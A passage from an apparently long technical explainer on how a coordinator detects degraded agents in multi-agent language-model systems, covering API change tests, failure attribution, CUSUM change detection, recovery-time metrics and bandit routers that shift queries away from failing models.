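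In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. The alterations were hidden watermarks and several kinds of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. The mildest quantization was much harder to detect. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the published version.

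That is cheap for an occasional audit but expensive every hour, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every candidate, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 method, logprob tracking, sends the single letter "x", requests one token and compares the average log probabilities with earlier ones. They tested it on 290 altered versions of five small models. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher test value than an unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

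| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The uncertainty ranges of the first and last methods overlap, so the clear advantage is price. These costs cover one sample per prompt per hour, and each comparison used ten samples from each side. At that rate, a coordinator would need about ten hours to collect enough new samples for a full comparison.

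Chauvin and colleagues also followed 189 services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, a little under one per service per year. They had no ground truth to check these suspected changes against. Of four providers they had asked about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. Only 23% of the services they could contact through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities, so logprob tracking would not work on most of them.

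Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. When temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is at its lowest, a model normally gives the same first token every time, even after a small change to the model. For a few prompts, which they call border inputs, two tokens are tied as the most likely, so the replies vary between them, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change vanishes if one token is the most likely, but grows without limit for almost any change if two are tied.

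To find border inputs, the method sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get different replies. It samples five of them 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every later check. If a prompt has two equally likely replies, three samples will all match a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. A single prompt would therefore give too many false alarms, so the method averages over all five.

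The method tested by Chauvin and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.90 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At the same price, the best alternative that also uses only output text, a variant of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.61. Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

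The new model may well have been better, but the test could not have shown whether it was. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between their distance and the difference in accuracy on programming tasks (*R*² = 0.39). A changed model is therefore a reason to run the known-answer questions, but not to exclude the agent.

A test that finds no change is also weak evidence that an agent is healthy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Model Equality Testing on unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the sampled prompts. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Cai and colleagues judged such tests unreliable against subtle model substitutions. Anthropic's routing error would have been hard to catch because, when it affected 0.8% of requests, a sample of 250 replies would have contained about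 two bad ones. Sticky routing could also have kept sending the tester's requests to a healthy server.

These tests also examine only the model, so they can reveal a changed backend and some serving faults, but not stale memory, an overfull context or a broken tool. Continuous monitoring helps with faults that come and go. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a Stability Monitor that does this by combining repeated tests over time, and reports large differences between providers that offered the same named model.

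### Which agent spoiled the chain?

A coordinator can trace a failed task to one agent in a pool, where a single agent works on each task, but in a chain of three, any of the agents could have caused the failure. If the same three always work together, the coordinator can't tell from failures alone which one has got worse, no matter how many failures it records.

A coordinator can identify a degraded agent by varying which agents work together. Suppose it picks three of its six agents at random for each chain, and one agent's accuracy has fallen from 85% to 55% while the others remain at 85%. If no step repairs another's errors, chains with the degraded agent succeed about 40% of the time. Chains with any particular healthy agent succeed about 53% of the time, since only some of them also include the degraded one. The coordinator can detect this gap without reading logs, but only over many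 tasks, and only if the agents can do each other's jobs.

Otherwise a person or a model has to read the record of the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well language models do this. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the decisive error in each failure, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The work took them 84 hours, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

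GPT-4o then looked for the same errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly split the log and kept the half that seemed to contain the error. The accuracies in the table are averages over automatically generated systems and one hand-built system, Magentic-One, both with and without giving GPT-4o the correct final answer. The token counts are for Magentic-One only.

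| Method | Right agent | Right step | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |

Reading the whole log identified the failing agent most accurately and cost the least, but it was still wrong nearly half the time. No method did much better than chance at finding the step where the error occurred, and on the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell almost to zero. Using two reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not consistently help. Today's models are far stronger and probably do better, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

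A coordinator can still use verdicts that are often wrong, because it needs a tally over many tasks. On Magentic-One, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for most failures. A high count may only mean that an agent does most of the work, so the coordinator should compare each agent's count with that agent's earlier counts.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions the target of attribution as well as the methods, arguing that a failure can have several defensible causes. The researchers asked models the same question several times at a high temperature, so that the answers varied, and scored the resulting ranking of suspects. The models did well on that measure, and the paper disputes the earlier near-random result. However, a ranking score is not comparable with the 14.2% above, and a list of plausible suspects is more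 useful to a developer than to a coordinator that must decide which agent to exclude.

Other researchers have built better training and test data. *ReCast* (2026) describes and uses Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators planted one error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This leaves little doubt about the cause, though planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses AgenTracer as a baseline, an attribution model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 2,500 labelled failures.

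### What if the judge is the degraded one?

A judge is usually a language model too, and it can degrade for the same reasons as an agent. If a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones starts accepting only 70% of right answers, the score of a healthy agent with 85% accuracy falls from 81% to 64% (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15). A sound judge would give nearly the same score, 63%, to an agent whose accuracy had dropped to 55%.

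A degraded judge lowers the scores of every agent it rates, while a degraded agent lowers only its own. Comparing each agent with its peers, as *MeshHeal* does, therefore protects against a judge that has become harsher towards everyone. It doesn't help if the judge has become unfair to one kind of answer, and it can hide a real decline when all the agents share a failing backend.

The coordinator can tell these cases apart by testing the judge too, using answers it already knows to be right or wrong. With a hundred right answers, it could easily detect a drop in the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 70%. The wrong answers are just as important, because a judge that accepts everything would pass a test made only of right ones. The endpoint tests also work on the judge's model and use even fewer resources.

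Several judges are safer than one if their errors differ. The coordinator can apply the Dawid-Skene method to judges as it would to workers. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) uses a rule that takes less computation. It is designed for evaluators that may be biased or hostile, and adjusts each one's weight according to how far its scores deviate. Both approaches fail if most of the judges degrade together, because the sound one then looks like the outlier, as happened with the three workers when two of them shared a model.

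Labelled answers are the better safeguard here, although people have to produce most of them. When labels are limited, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) favours using them to calibrate all the judges rather than to pick a few. When there are too few labels even for that, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes how to estimate, without any labels, how far to trust a single panel decision. The coordinator could use this estimate to decide which cases to send to a person.

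## How many answers must it see before it acts?

The coordinator receives one score at a time from a judge, a test or a comparison with other agents, and must decide how many bad scores justify excluding an agent. One is far too few, because in the six-agent example a wrong answer is only three times as likely from the degraded agent (45%) as from a healthy one (15%). Suppose there is initially a 1% chance that a given agent has degraded. A wrong answer raises the odds from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%. Three wrong answers in a row raise them to 27:99, or about 21%. A coordinator that excluded agents at their first wrong answer would, on average, exclude a healthy agent after fewer than seven of its answers.

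Waiting has a cost too. Until the coordinator excludes it, the degraded agent gives about three extra wrong answers in every ten.

### The cumulative-sum test

Factories faced this problem long before language models existed, because a machine that drifts out of adjustment keeps producing parts. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain the test and the theory Gary Lorden later built around it. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM alarms to language-model agents.

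The test needs the agent's normal accuracy and the accuracy it would have after the fault, such as 85% and 55%.

1. Turn each score into evidence. Divide the probability of that score from a degraded agent by its probability from a healthy one, and take the natural logarithm. This is the log-likelihood ratio. A wrong answer counts ln(0.45/0.15) = +1.10, and a right one ln(0.55/0.85) = −0.44.
2. Add the number to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, set it back to zero. In symbols, *W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *Z*ₙ), where *Z*ₙ is the log-likelihood ratio of answer *n* and *W*₀ is zero.
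3. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold *h*.

Taking logarithms lets the coordinator add evidence where it would otherwise have to multiply odds. A short run of answers might look like this:

| Answer | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0 | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 1.76 | 2.86 |

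The reset at zero prevents an agent's past good answers from delaying the detection of a new fault. A healthy agent's log-likelihood ratios average −0.21, so without the reset its sum would be about −62 after 300 answers. If the agent then fell to 55%, it would need about 240 answers just to bring the sum back to zero. The reset is also statistically justified because the coordinator does not know when the fault began, and the running sum equals the evidence for a fault at whichever possible starting point makes that evidence strongest.

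### How the threshold limits false alarms

The threshold *h* controls how often the test flags a healthy agent. On average, at least *e*^*h* answers pass between false alarms. With *h* = ln 1,000, or about 6.91, that average is at least 1,000 answers. The earliest possible alarm then comes after seven wrong answers in a row.

The guarantee follows from a betting argument. The likelihood ratio, before taking logarithms, behaves like a gambler's stake that starts at 1. A wrong answer multiplies the stake by 3 and a right one by 0.647. If the agent is healthy, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 0.647 = 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most one chance in 1,000 of ever reaching 1,000. Each reset starts a new gambler, so the test needs at least 1,000 starts, on average, before one reaches the threshold, and each start uses at least one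 answer.

The real interval is longer than the guaranteed one because many starts use more than one answer and most sums that cross the threshold overshoot it. For this example, a closer approximation gives an interval of roughly 9,000 answers.

### How long detection takes

After the fault, the log-likelihood ratios average more than zero and the sum tends to climb. The average climb per answer is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell two probability distributions apart. If accuracy falls from *a*₀ to *a*₁, it is

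*D* = *a*₁ ln(*a*₁/*a*₀) + (1 − *a*₁) ln((1 − *a*₁)/(1 − *a*₀)).

For a fall from 0.85 to 0.55, *D* = 0.55 × (−0.435) + 0.45 × 1.099 = 0.255 nats, where a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit. At 0.255 per answer, the sum takes about 6.91/0.255 = 27 answers to reach the threshold. In general, the delay is approximately *h*/*D*.

Lorden's *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) proposed simple rules for such problems and showed that they are nearly optimal when false alarms are rare. CUSUM is one of these rules, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain. When γ is large, no rule that averages at least γ observations between false alarms can have a worst-case expected delay much below ln γ/*D*. The worst case is taken over both the moment of the change and the scores before it. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard for every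 γ, if its threshold makes the average interval between false alarms exactly γ observations.

The table applies the formula to three faults. In each row, the test has the right settings for that fault, and *h* is ln 1,000. The last column multiplies the delay by the accuracy lost, which gives the number of extra wrong answers compared with a healthy agent.

| Accuracy after the fault | *D* per answer | Answers before the alarm | Accuracy lost | Extra wrong answers |
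|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.399 | 5 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.55 | 0.255 | 27 | 0.30 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 0.034 | 204 | 0.10 | 20 |

A mild fault can therefore cause more wrong answers before detection than a severe one. An agent that falls to 75% accuracy adds fewer errors per answer than one that falls to 10%, but the coordinator needs 40 times as many answers to detect it. For small falls, *D* shrinks roughly with the square of the accuracy lost, so halving the fall roughly quadruples the delay and doubles the number of extra wrong answers. A three-point fall, from 85% to 82%, would take about 2,000 answers to detect and cause about 60 extra wrong ones. These figures assume that the fault lasts long enough to be detected. If an agent recovers from a ten-point fall after 100 answers, it gives only about ten extra wrong answers, and the coordinator will probably never notice the fault.

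All these delays are approximate because the formula ignores the overshoot at the threshold and the resets after the fault. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) sets out the theory needed to correct for overshoot. With both corrections, the delay of 5 stays at about 5, the delay of 27 falls to about 26, and the delay of 204 falls to a little over 180. These delays are also averages, so a coordinator may wait much longer.

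### Choosing the threshold

The guaranteed interval grows exponentially with *h*, while the delay grows only in proportion to it, so making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay. For the fall to 55%, raising the guarantee from 1,000 to 10,000 answers increases the delay from 27 answers to 36 and adds about three wrong answers. For the fall to 75%, the same change adds 68 answers to the delay and about seven wrong answers. Whether the longer delay is worthwhile depends on what the system loses when it excludes a healthy agent.

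A coordinator can also start from the delay it can tolerate. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, takes this approach, fixing the delay for a given fault and then minimising false alarms. If the operator accepts no more than five extra wrong answers from an agent that falls to 55% accuracy, the alarm has to come after about 17 answers. The threshold is then about 4.25, which guarantees only 70 answers between false alarms. A five-answer limit is therefore too strict for a system that can't tolerate frequent false exclusions.

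### What slows detection down

The 27-answer delay applies when the coordinator immediately receives a correct score for every answer. A judge's mistakes make the decline look smaller, which lengthens the delay. A judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones. It therefore accepts 78% of a healthy agent's answers (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15) and 54% of those from an agent whose accuracy has fallen to 55%. *D* drops to 0.141 and the delay rises from 27 answers to about 49, with about 15 extra wrong answers instead of 8. With the more lenient judge considered earlier, which accepted 30% of wrong answers, the delay would be about 78 answers.

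The same judge's errors increase the delay by a slightly larger factor for mild faults than for severe ones. The delay rises from 204 answers to about 400 for a fall to 75%, and from 5 to about 8 for a fall to 10%.

These delays are measured in the agent's own answers. If the agent gets a sixth of the queries, the whole system must handle six times as many tasks, so 27 answers take about 163 tasks and 49 take about 295. The number of extra wrong answers stays the same, because healthy agents handle the other tasks. A coordinator that has already started sending the suspect less work will wait even longer.

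Scoring only a sample of answers means less judging but delays the coordinator's response. If the judge checks one answer in ten, the coordinator still needs about 27 scores, but the agent gives 270 answers in the meantime, including about 80 extra wrong ones. One compromise is to sample an agent's answers until its running sum begins to rise, then score every one.

Late feedback adds to the delay. If each score arrives 20 answers late, the alarm comes after 47 answers and the system accepts about 14 more wrong ones. Feedback from people can take days, and a busy agent may give thousands of answers in that time.

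Monitoring more agents produces more false alarms. In *A Quantum Speedup in Localizing Transmission Loss Change in Optical Networks* (2025), each link of an optical network has its own CUSUM, and the system raises an alarm as soon as any of them crosses the threshold. A coordinator can monitor its agents in the same way. With *h* = ln 1,000, the guarantee allows an average of up to one false alarm per 1,000 answers from each agent, so if each agent gives 1,000 answers, six agents could produce an average of up to six false alarms and a hundred agents up to a hundred.

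The coordinator can offset this by adding the logarithm of the number of agents to every threshold. For six agents, *h* becomes ln 6,000, and the delay in detecting a fall to 55% rises from 27 answers to 34. For a hundred agents, the delay rises to 45 answers.

A coordinator can act after fewer answers if each one gives it more evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's bound to the tokens of a model's output, with 33 measurements per token. Under a simplified statistical model, it estimates that each token supplies about 3.5 nats of evidence. That is nearly 14 times as much as a right-or-wrong score supplies for an agent whose accuracy has fallen to 55%. The estimate applies to the start of a hallucination rather than a lasting decline in quality, but it suggests that a coordinator loses a lot of information by reducing each answer to right or wrong.

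### Fixed thresholds, moving windows and CUSUM

CUSUM has simpler alternatives. The oldest is Walter Shewhart's control chart, which raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that it ignores all earlier measurements, so it can be slow to detect small changes.

A single right-or-wrong score is too coarse for such a chart, but a coordinator can score answers in batches of 20 and raise an alarm when at least eight are wrong. A healthy agent triggers the alarm in 0.6% of batches, or about once in 3,400 answers. An agent whose accuracy has fallen to 55% triggers it in 75% of batches, so detection takes about 27 answers on average if the fault starts with a new batch, and usually longer if it starts mid-batch. At best, the delay is about the same as CUSUM's, but false alarms are more than twice as frequent.

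Fixed limits suit large changes, and operators often set them high to reduce false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues, for instance, reported a change in a model service only if their test statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean and also exceeded an absolute minimum. Hourly checks on 189 services produce more than half a million readings in four months. If the noise followed a normal distribution, a limit of three standard deviations with no absolute minimum would have produced about 700 false alarms. However, the high limit misses small changes.

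A moving window uses more of the past by counting the wrong answers among the last *n*. Lai's *Control Charts Based on Weighted Sums* studies a general version that can give recent observations more weight, and compares its false-alarm intervals and delays with those of Shewhart's chart. Choosing *n* is difficult because the right size depends on how far accuracy falls. Five answers may be enough to reveal a fall to 10%. For a fall to 55%, 20 answers are more suitable, because a healthy agent averages three wrong and the degraded one nine. But ten answers after the fault, half the window still dates from before it, and the expected count is only six. A fall to 75% needs a window of 100 or more, which would respond slowly to a larger fall.

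CUSUM uses every answer since its last reset, whether that was two answers ago or two hundred, rather than a fixed window. A well-chosen window can perform nearly as well as CUSUM on the fault it suits, so CUSUM's advantage is mostly that the coordinator doesn't have to choose a length.

| Rule | What the coordinator must know beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The normal range of a score or batch | Slow on small, lasting declines |
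| Moving window | Normal accuracy and a suitable window length | One length cannot suit every fault |
| CUSUM | Normal accuracy and accuracy after the fault | Wrong settings cause delays or false alarms |

Nobody knows in advance how far an agent's accuracy will fall. If the coordinator sets CUSUM for a fall to 55% and accuracy drops to 10%, the alarm takes about 7 answers, only slightly more than the 5 it would take if set for 10%. If accuracy drops only to 75%, the running sum falls by an average of 0.05 per answer, so *h*/*D* no longer estimates the delay and the alarm depends on a chance run of wrong answers. With *h* = ln 1,000, that takes roughly 250 answers, and the wait grows exponentially with the threshold. Setting the test for 75% instead makes it slower to detect larger falls, with a fall to 55% taking about 43 answers.

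A coordinator could run both versions side by side, with slightly higher thresholds. Lorden's 1971 paper also covered faults of unknown size. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe the solution, which considers a range of possible faults and uses the one that best fits the scores. It is nearly optimal for each fault in that range when false alarms are rare, but it takes more computation.

An operator who knows how often agents fail can also use that rate in the Shiryaev test, which Veeravalli and Banerjee also describe. The test starts with a probability that the change occurs at each step and updates it with each observation. In their example, the average of a noisy signal shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see on a plot, and the test needs about 500 observations to detect it. Few operators of language-model agents have good enough records to estimate the starting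 probability.

### When the normal level is uncertain

A mistake about an agent's normal accuracy can do more harm than a mistake about the fault. If the coordinator believes a healthy agent is right 85% of the time when the real figure is 80%, the bet in the earlier argument is no longer fair, and the guaranteed interval between false alarms drops from 1,000 answers to about 56. Errors this large are not unusual when the estimate comes from only 100 answers. If a judge supplies the scores, the baseline has to be the judge's normal acceptance rate (78% in the example above), not the agent's true accuracy.

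Even a sound agent will make more mistakes if users start asking harder questions, and this can look like a decline. The calculations above also assume independent answers, but errors may come in clusters, for example when a difficult job produces a series of related queries. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests looking for a change in how each score depends on the ones before it. A simpler precaution is to keep a separate baseline for each kind of query and compare agents on the same kind of work.

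Scores on a scale need a different calculation. Basic CUSUM requires the full probability distribution of the scores before and after the fault, which is hard to obtain for a judge that gives marks from 0 to 10. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) develops tests for data that stay within known limits but whose exact distribution is unknown.

Sometimes an agent gets worse before the coordinator has a baseline to compare it with. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models that worked with their earlier dialogue in context lost accuracy within the first 20 turns. Measures of coherence and stability rose while accuracy fell, because the failing model's replies became more alike. The consistency score fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but only long after the model had lost most of its accuracy. A detector that learned its baseline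 from the start of such a conversation would treat the decline as normal. The coordinator therefore needs a baseline from fresh sessions and a measure that tracks correctness.

### MTTR-A and the time to recover

Engineers usually measure the whole of an interruption, and detection is only part of it. Mean time to recovery (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until service resumes. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts this measure to multi-agent systems by averaging the time between the detection of a "cognitive fault", such as drifting reasoning, and the return of coherent reasoning. The paper divides each episode into the time taken to detect the fault, choose a response and carry it out.

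The definition is ambiguous about whether recovery time includes detection. The formula measures recovery time from when the system detects the fault, but the breakdown counts detection as part of the recovery. Under the formula, an agent that gave wrong answers for 27 turns before the alarm would have the same recovery time as one caught immediately.

To test the measure, Or ran a simulated workflow 200 times. The workflow was built with LangGraph, a software framework for agents. The first step searched a collection of news articles for a query. The second compared the query with the best match and declared a fault if their similarity was below 0.6, or occasionally at random. The last step chose one of four responses, and the times for deciding on it and carrying it out were simulated.

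| Response | Runs | Median recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the tool | 42 | 4.46 s |
| Make a new plan | 93 | 5.94 s |
| Roll back to an earlier state | 44 | 6.99 s |
| Ask a person to approve | 21 | 12.22 s |

The overall median recovery time was 6.21 seconds, and 90% of recoveries took no more than 10.73 seconds. The average time between faults was 6.73 seconds. From the median and the average time between faults, Or calculates a normalised recovery ratio of 1 − 6.21/6.73 = 0.077 and concludes that the system spent about 8% of its time on corrective action.

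That conclusion does not follow. Or's proof shows that the ratio is a lower limit on the share of time the system works properly, so 0.077 does not measure how much time went on repairs. The paper's formula for uptime divides the time between faults by the sum of that time and the recovery time, which gives 6.73/(6.73 + 6.21), or about 52%. By these figures, the workflow spent nearly half its time recovering.

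The recovery times mostly reflect the delays Or put into the simulation. A real person would often take far longer than 12 seconds to approve a change. Or acknowledges the controlled delays and recommends testing the measure on real systems.

The experiment also didn't check whether answers were right after a recovery, only how quickly the workflow resumed. The paper deliberately leaves out accuracy and suggests reporting task success alongside MTTR-A. Without such a check, an agent that retries a tool in four seconds and then gives another wrong answer counts as recovered. To cover gray failure, timing would have to start when the agent's accuracy falls and stop only when the system's answers are as accurate as before.

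## How does a router shift queries to healthier agents?

With the detectors described so far, the coordinator acts only after an alarm. A router, the part of the coordinator that picks an agent for each query, can respond earlier and more gradually, because every new score can influence its next choice. Several recent routers for language models treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named for a gambler who must decide which slot machine's arm to pull next without knowing the payouts.

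A router receives a score only for the agent it chose, unless it also sends the query to the others. Sending a query to the agent with the best record (exploitation) will probably get a good answer now. Sending it to an agent with a thin or outdated record (exploration) tests whether that agent has become the better choice. A router that only exploits might never detect that a repaired agent works again.

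### The upper-confidence-bound rule

A common compromise is the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule. For each agent, the router calculates

index = average score + *c* × √(ln *t*/*n*),

where *n* is the number of scores it has for that agent, *t* is the number of queries so far and *c* sets how much it explores. It then picks the agent with the highest index. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, so an agent can earn a query through a good record or a short one.

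Suppose agent A has been right on 85% of 400 answers and agent B on 80% of 40, and *c* is 0.5. A's index is 0.85 + 0.06 = 0.91 and B's is 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00, so B gets the next query despite its lower average. If B stays at 80%, its bonus shrinks as it answers more queries, and A's index exceeds B's after about 85 more.

The rule works well as long as each agent's accuracy stays the same. If it changes, an average over the agent's whole history is slow to reflect the change. Suppose A has been right on 85% of 1,000 answers and B is right 75% of the time, and A's accuracy now falls to 55%. Without the bonuses, the router would keep choosing A until A's lifetime average dropped below 75%, which would take about 500 more answers. B would have got about 100 more of those right. If A's 85% average came from 10,000 answers, the router would keep choosing A for about another 5,000.

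The router can shift queries more easily in the six-agent example because no agent starts with a lead, so a small dip puts the degraded agent behind the other five. It is slower to shift queries away from an agent that used to be clearly the best, which is also the agent with the most work.

### Sliding windows and forgetting

Garivier and Moulines analysed two repairs in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems* (2011). A sliding window calculates the average and the bonus from only the last few hundred queries. Exponential forgetting multiplies the weight of every old score by a factor γ, slightly below 1, each time a new query arrives, so the memory is about 1/(1 − γ) queries long. With either repair, the router eventually retries an agent it has stopped choosing, because the agent's bonus grows as its old scores drop out or fade.

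The right length of memory depends on how often agents change. Garivier and Moulines recommend γ = 1 − ¼√(*changes*/*queries*) for scores between 0 and 1. Four changes in 10,000 queries would give γ = 0.995 and a memory of 200 queries. They proved that both methods come close to the best any router can guarantee when accuracy changes abruptly. However, this tuning requires knowing the number of changes in advance.

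The table uses agents A and B again, with a router that is given B's accuracy, uses no bonus and discounts once per answer from A. The third column compares A's answers with those B would have given, and the last column gives the standard error of A's estimated accuracy while A is healthy.

| Memory, in answers | Answers before A falls behind B | Avoidable wrong answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
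| 20 (γ = 0.95) | 8 | 2 | 5.7 points |
| 100 (γ = 0.99) | 40 | 8 | 2.5 points |
| 333 (γ = 0.997) | 135 | 27 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 (γ = 0.999) | 405 | 81 | 0.8 points |

The shortest memory, 20, reacts fastest, but its estimate is so noisy that a healthy A appears worse than B about 5% of the time. Each query sent to B by mistake is 10 percentage points less likely to be answered correctly. If A degrades once in 10,000 queries, a memory of 20 therefore adds about 50 wrong answers through false switches and avoids six when A degrades, compared with a memory of 100. A memory of 333 adds almost no false switches but gives 19 more wrong answers when A degrades. A memory of 100 is the best of the four settings here, but it would be too short if the router had to distinguish A from a B that was nearly as good.

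A window of 200 answers is about as noisy as a forgetting factor of γ = 0.99, but it takes 67 answers to rank A below B, compared with 40 for the forgetting factor, because it weights all 200 scores equally. However, 200 answers after the fault, the window has dropped every pre-fault score, while the forgetting factor still gives those scores 13% of the weight.

If old scores fade with every query to the system, an agent that receives a sixth of the queries contributes only about 55 of the 333 answers in the router's memory. The router's estimate of that agent's health is therefore much noisier than its estimate for an agent with most of the traffic.

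### Forgetting only after a change

A third approach is CUSUM-UCB, which Liu, Lee and Shroff proposed in 2018. It runs the cumulative-sum test on each agent's scores and deletes an agent's history only when the test raises an alarm. While the agents' performance is stable, the estimates are as precise as those of ordinary UCB. The router also sends a small share of its queries to agents at random, because the test can't detect a change in an agent that receives no queries.

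After a reset, the suspect agent has no history and therefore a very large bonus, so the router sends it more work straight after the alarm. Suppose *c* is 0.5, the system has handled 1,100 queries and B has given 300 answers at 75%. B's index is about 0.83, and a reset agent that now answers 55% correctly would receive about 23 queries before its index fell below B's. A coordinator could avoid most of this by keeping the scores that caused the alarm and deleting only the older ones. Resets also don't help with declines too small to trigger the test, whereas forgetting eventually accounts for any lasting decline.

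### ParetoBandit and a silent decline

Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, tested forgetting on the kind of fault that concerns a coordinator most. ParetoBandit is a router for language models that maximises answer quality under a limit on average cost per request. It is a contextual bandit, meaning it predicts each model's score from features of the query, in this case 26 numbers that summarise the prompt. Its method, LinUCB, fits a separate linear formula for each model. The router adds a bonus for uncertainty to each predicted score, subtracts a penalty for price and picks the model with the highest total. The penalty rises if recent spending exceeds the limit.

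The router multiplies each score's weight by a forgetting factor of 0.997 per request, so a score has 37% of its original weight after 333 requests and 5% after 1,000. Taberner-Miller chose the factor together with the amount of exploration, and notes that tuning for a single objective typically results in no forgetting. An operator who tuned a router only on a quiet period would therefore make it slow to react to a fault.

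The router also gives a staleness bonus to models it has left idle. It divides the variance in the exploration term by 0.997 for each idle request, up to a 200-fold increase, which makes the bonus about 14 times as large. By the formula, 608 idle requests enlarge the bonus only about 2.5 times, and reaching the cap takes more than 1,700.

The experiment used three models and 1,824 prompts from nine public benchmarks. Before the experiment, DeepSeek-R1 scored each model's answer to every prompt from 0 to 1.

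| Model | Cost per request | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | $0.000029 | 0.793 |
| Mistral-Large | $0.00053 | 0.923 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | $0.015 | 0.932 |

For the first 608 prompts, everything worked normally. For the next 608, Taberner-Miller lowered Mistral's score to 0.75, about 18% below normal, but left its price and availability unchanged. Mistral's quality returned to normal for the last 608. The results below are for the middle of three budgets, $0.00066 per request. The system's score during the fault is estimated from the traffic shares, excluding Gemini's small share. The same calculation reproduces the two published scores.

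| | Before | During the fault | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's score | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Mistral's share of requests | 71% | 50% | 54% |
| System's average score | 0.885 | about 0.77 | 0.863 |

The router detected the decline from scores alone. It stayed within 1% of its budget at worst, while a version without budget control overspent by up to 6.9 times.

### Why half the traffic stayed

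Taberner-Miller gives no explicit reason why Mistral kept half the requests, but the prices and scores suggest several.

Gemini was the good replacement for the degraded Mistral, but a request to it cost about 23 times the per-request budget. The router could therefore send it only about 4% of requests, even with all the others going to Llama. For most queries the alternative was Llama, which had an average score of 0.793 against the degraded Mistral's 0.75, so moving 21% of the traffic from Mistral to Llama improved the system's average by only about 0.01. Without a budget limit, the router moved far more work to Gemini. The router's average score then held steady at about 0.93, and its costs rose by 24%.

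Averages also hide differences between prompts. A small model such as Llama probably scores well below 0.75 on some of the harder prompts, and a degraded Mistral would still have been the better choice for those. So it may have been right to keep part of the traffic on Mistral.

Old scores also help explain the 50%, which is an average over the whole faulty period, including the early requests when those scores still dominated the router's estimates. If the router had compared average scores alone, Mistral's estimate would have taken at least 460 of the 608 requests to fall below Llama's. The price penalty favours Llama and would have shifted the router's preference sooner, but a large share of the period must still have passed before the estimates reflected the fault.

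The router's slow return to Mistral after the repair is harder to justify, because Mistral was again much better than Llama and cheap enough to use. After 608 requests, Mistral had regained only four of the 21 percentage points of traffic it had lost. The staleness bonus can't have contributed much, because a model that answers half the requests is never idle for long.

### How severe a fault can it recover from?

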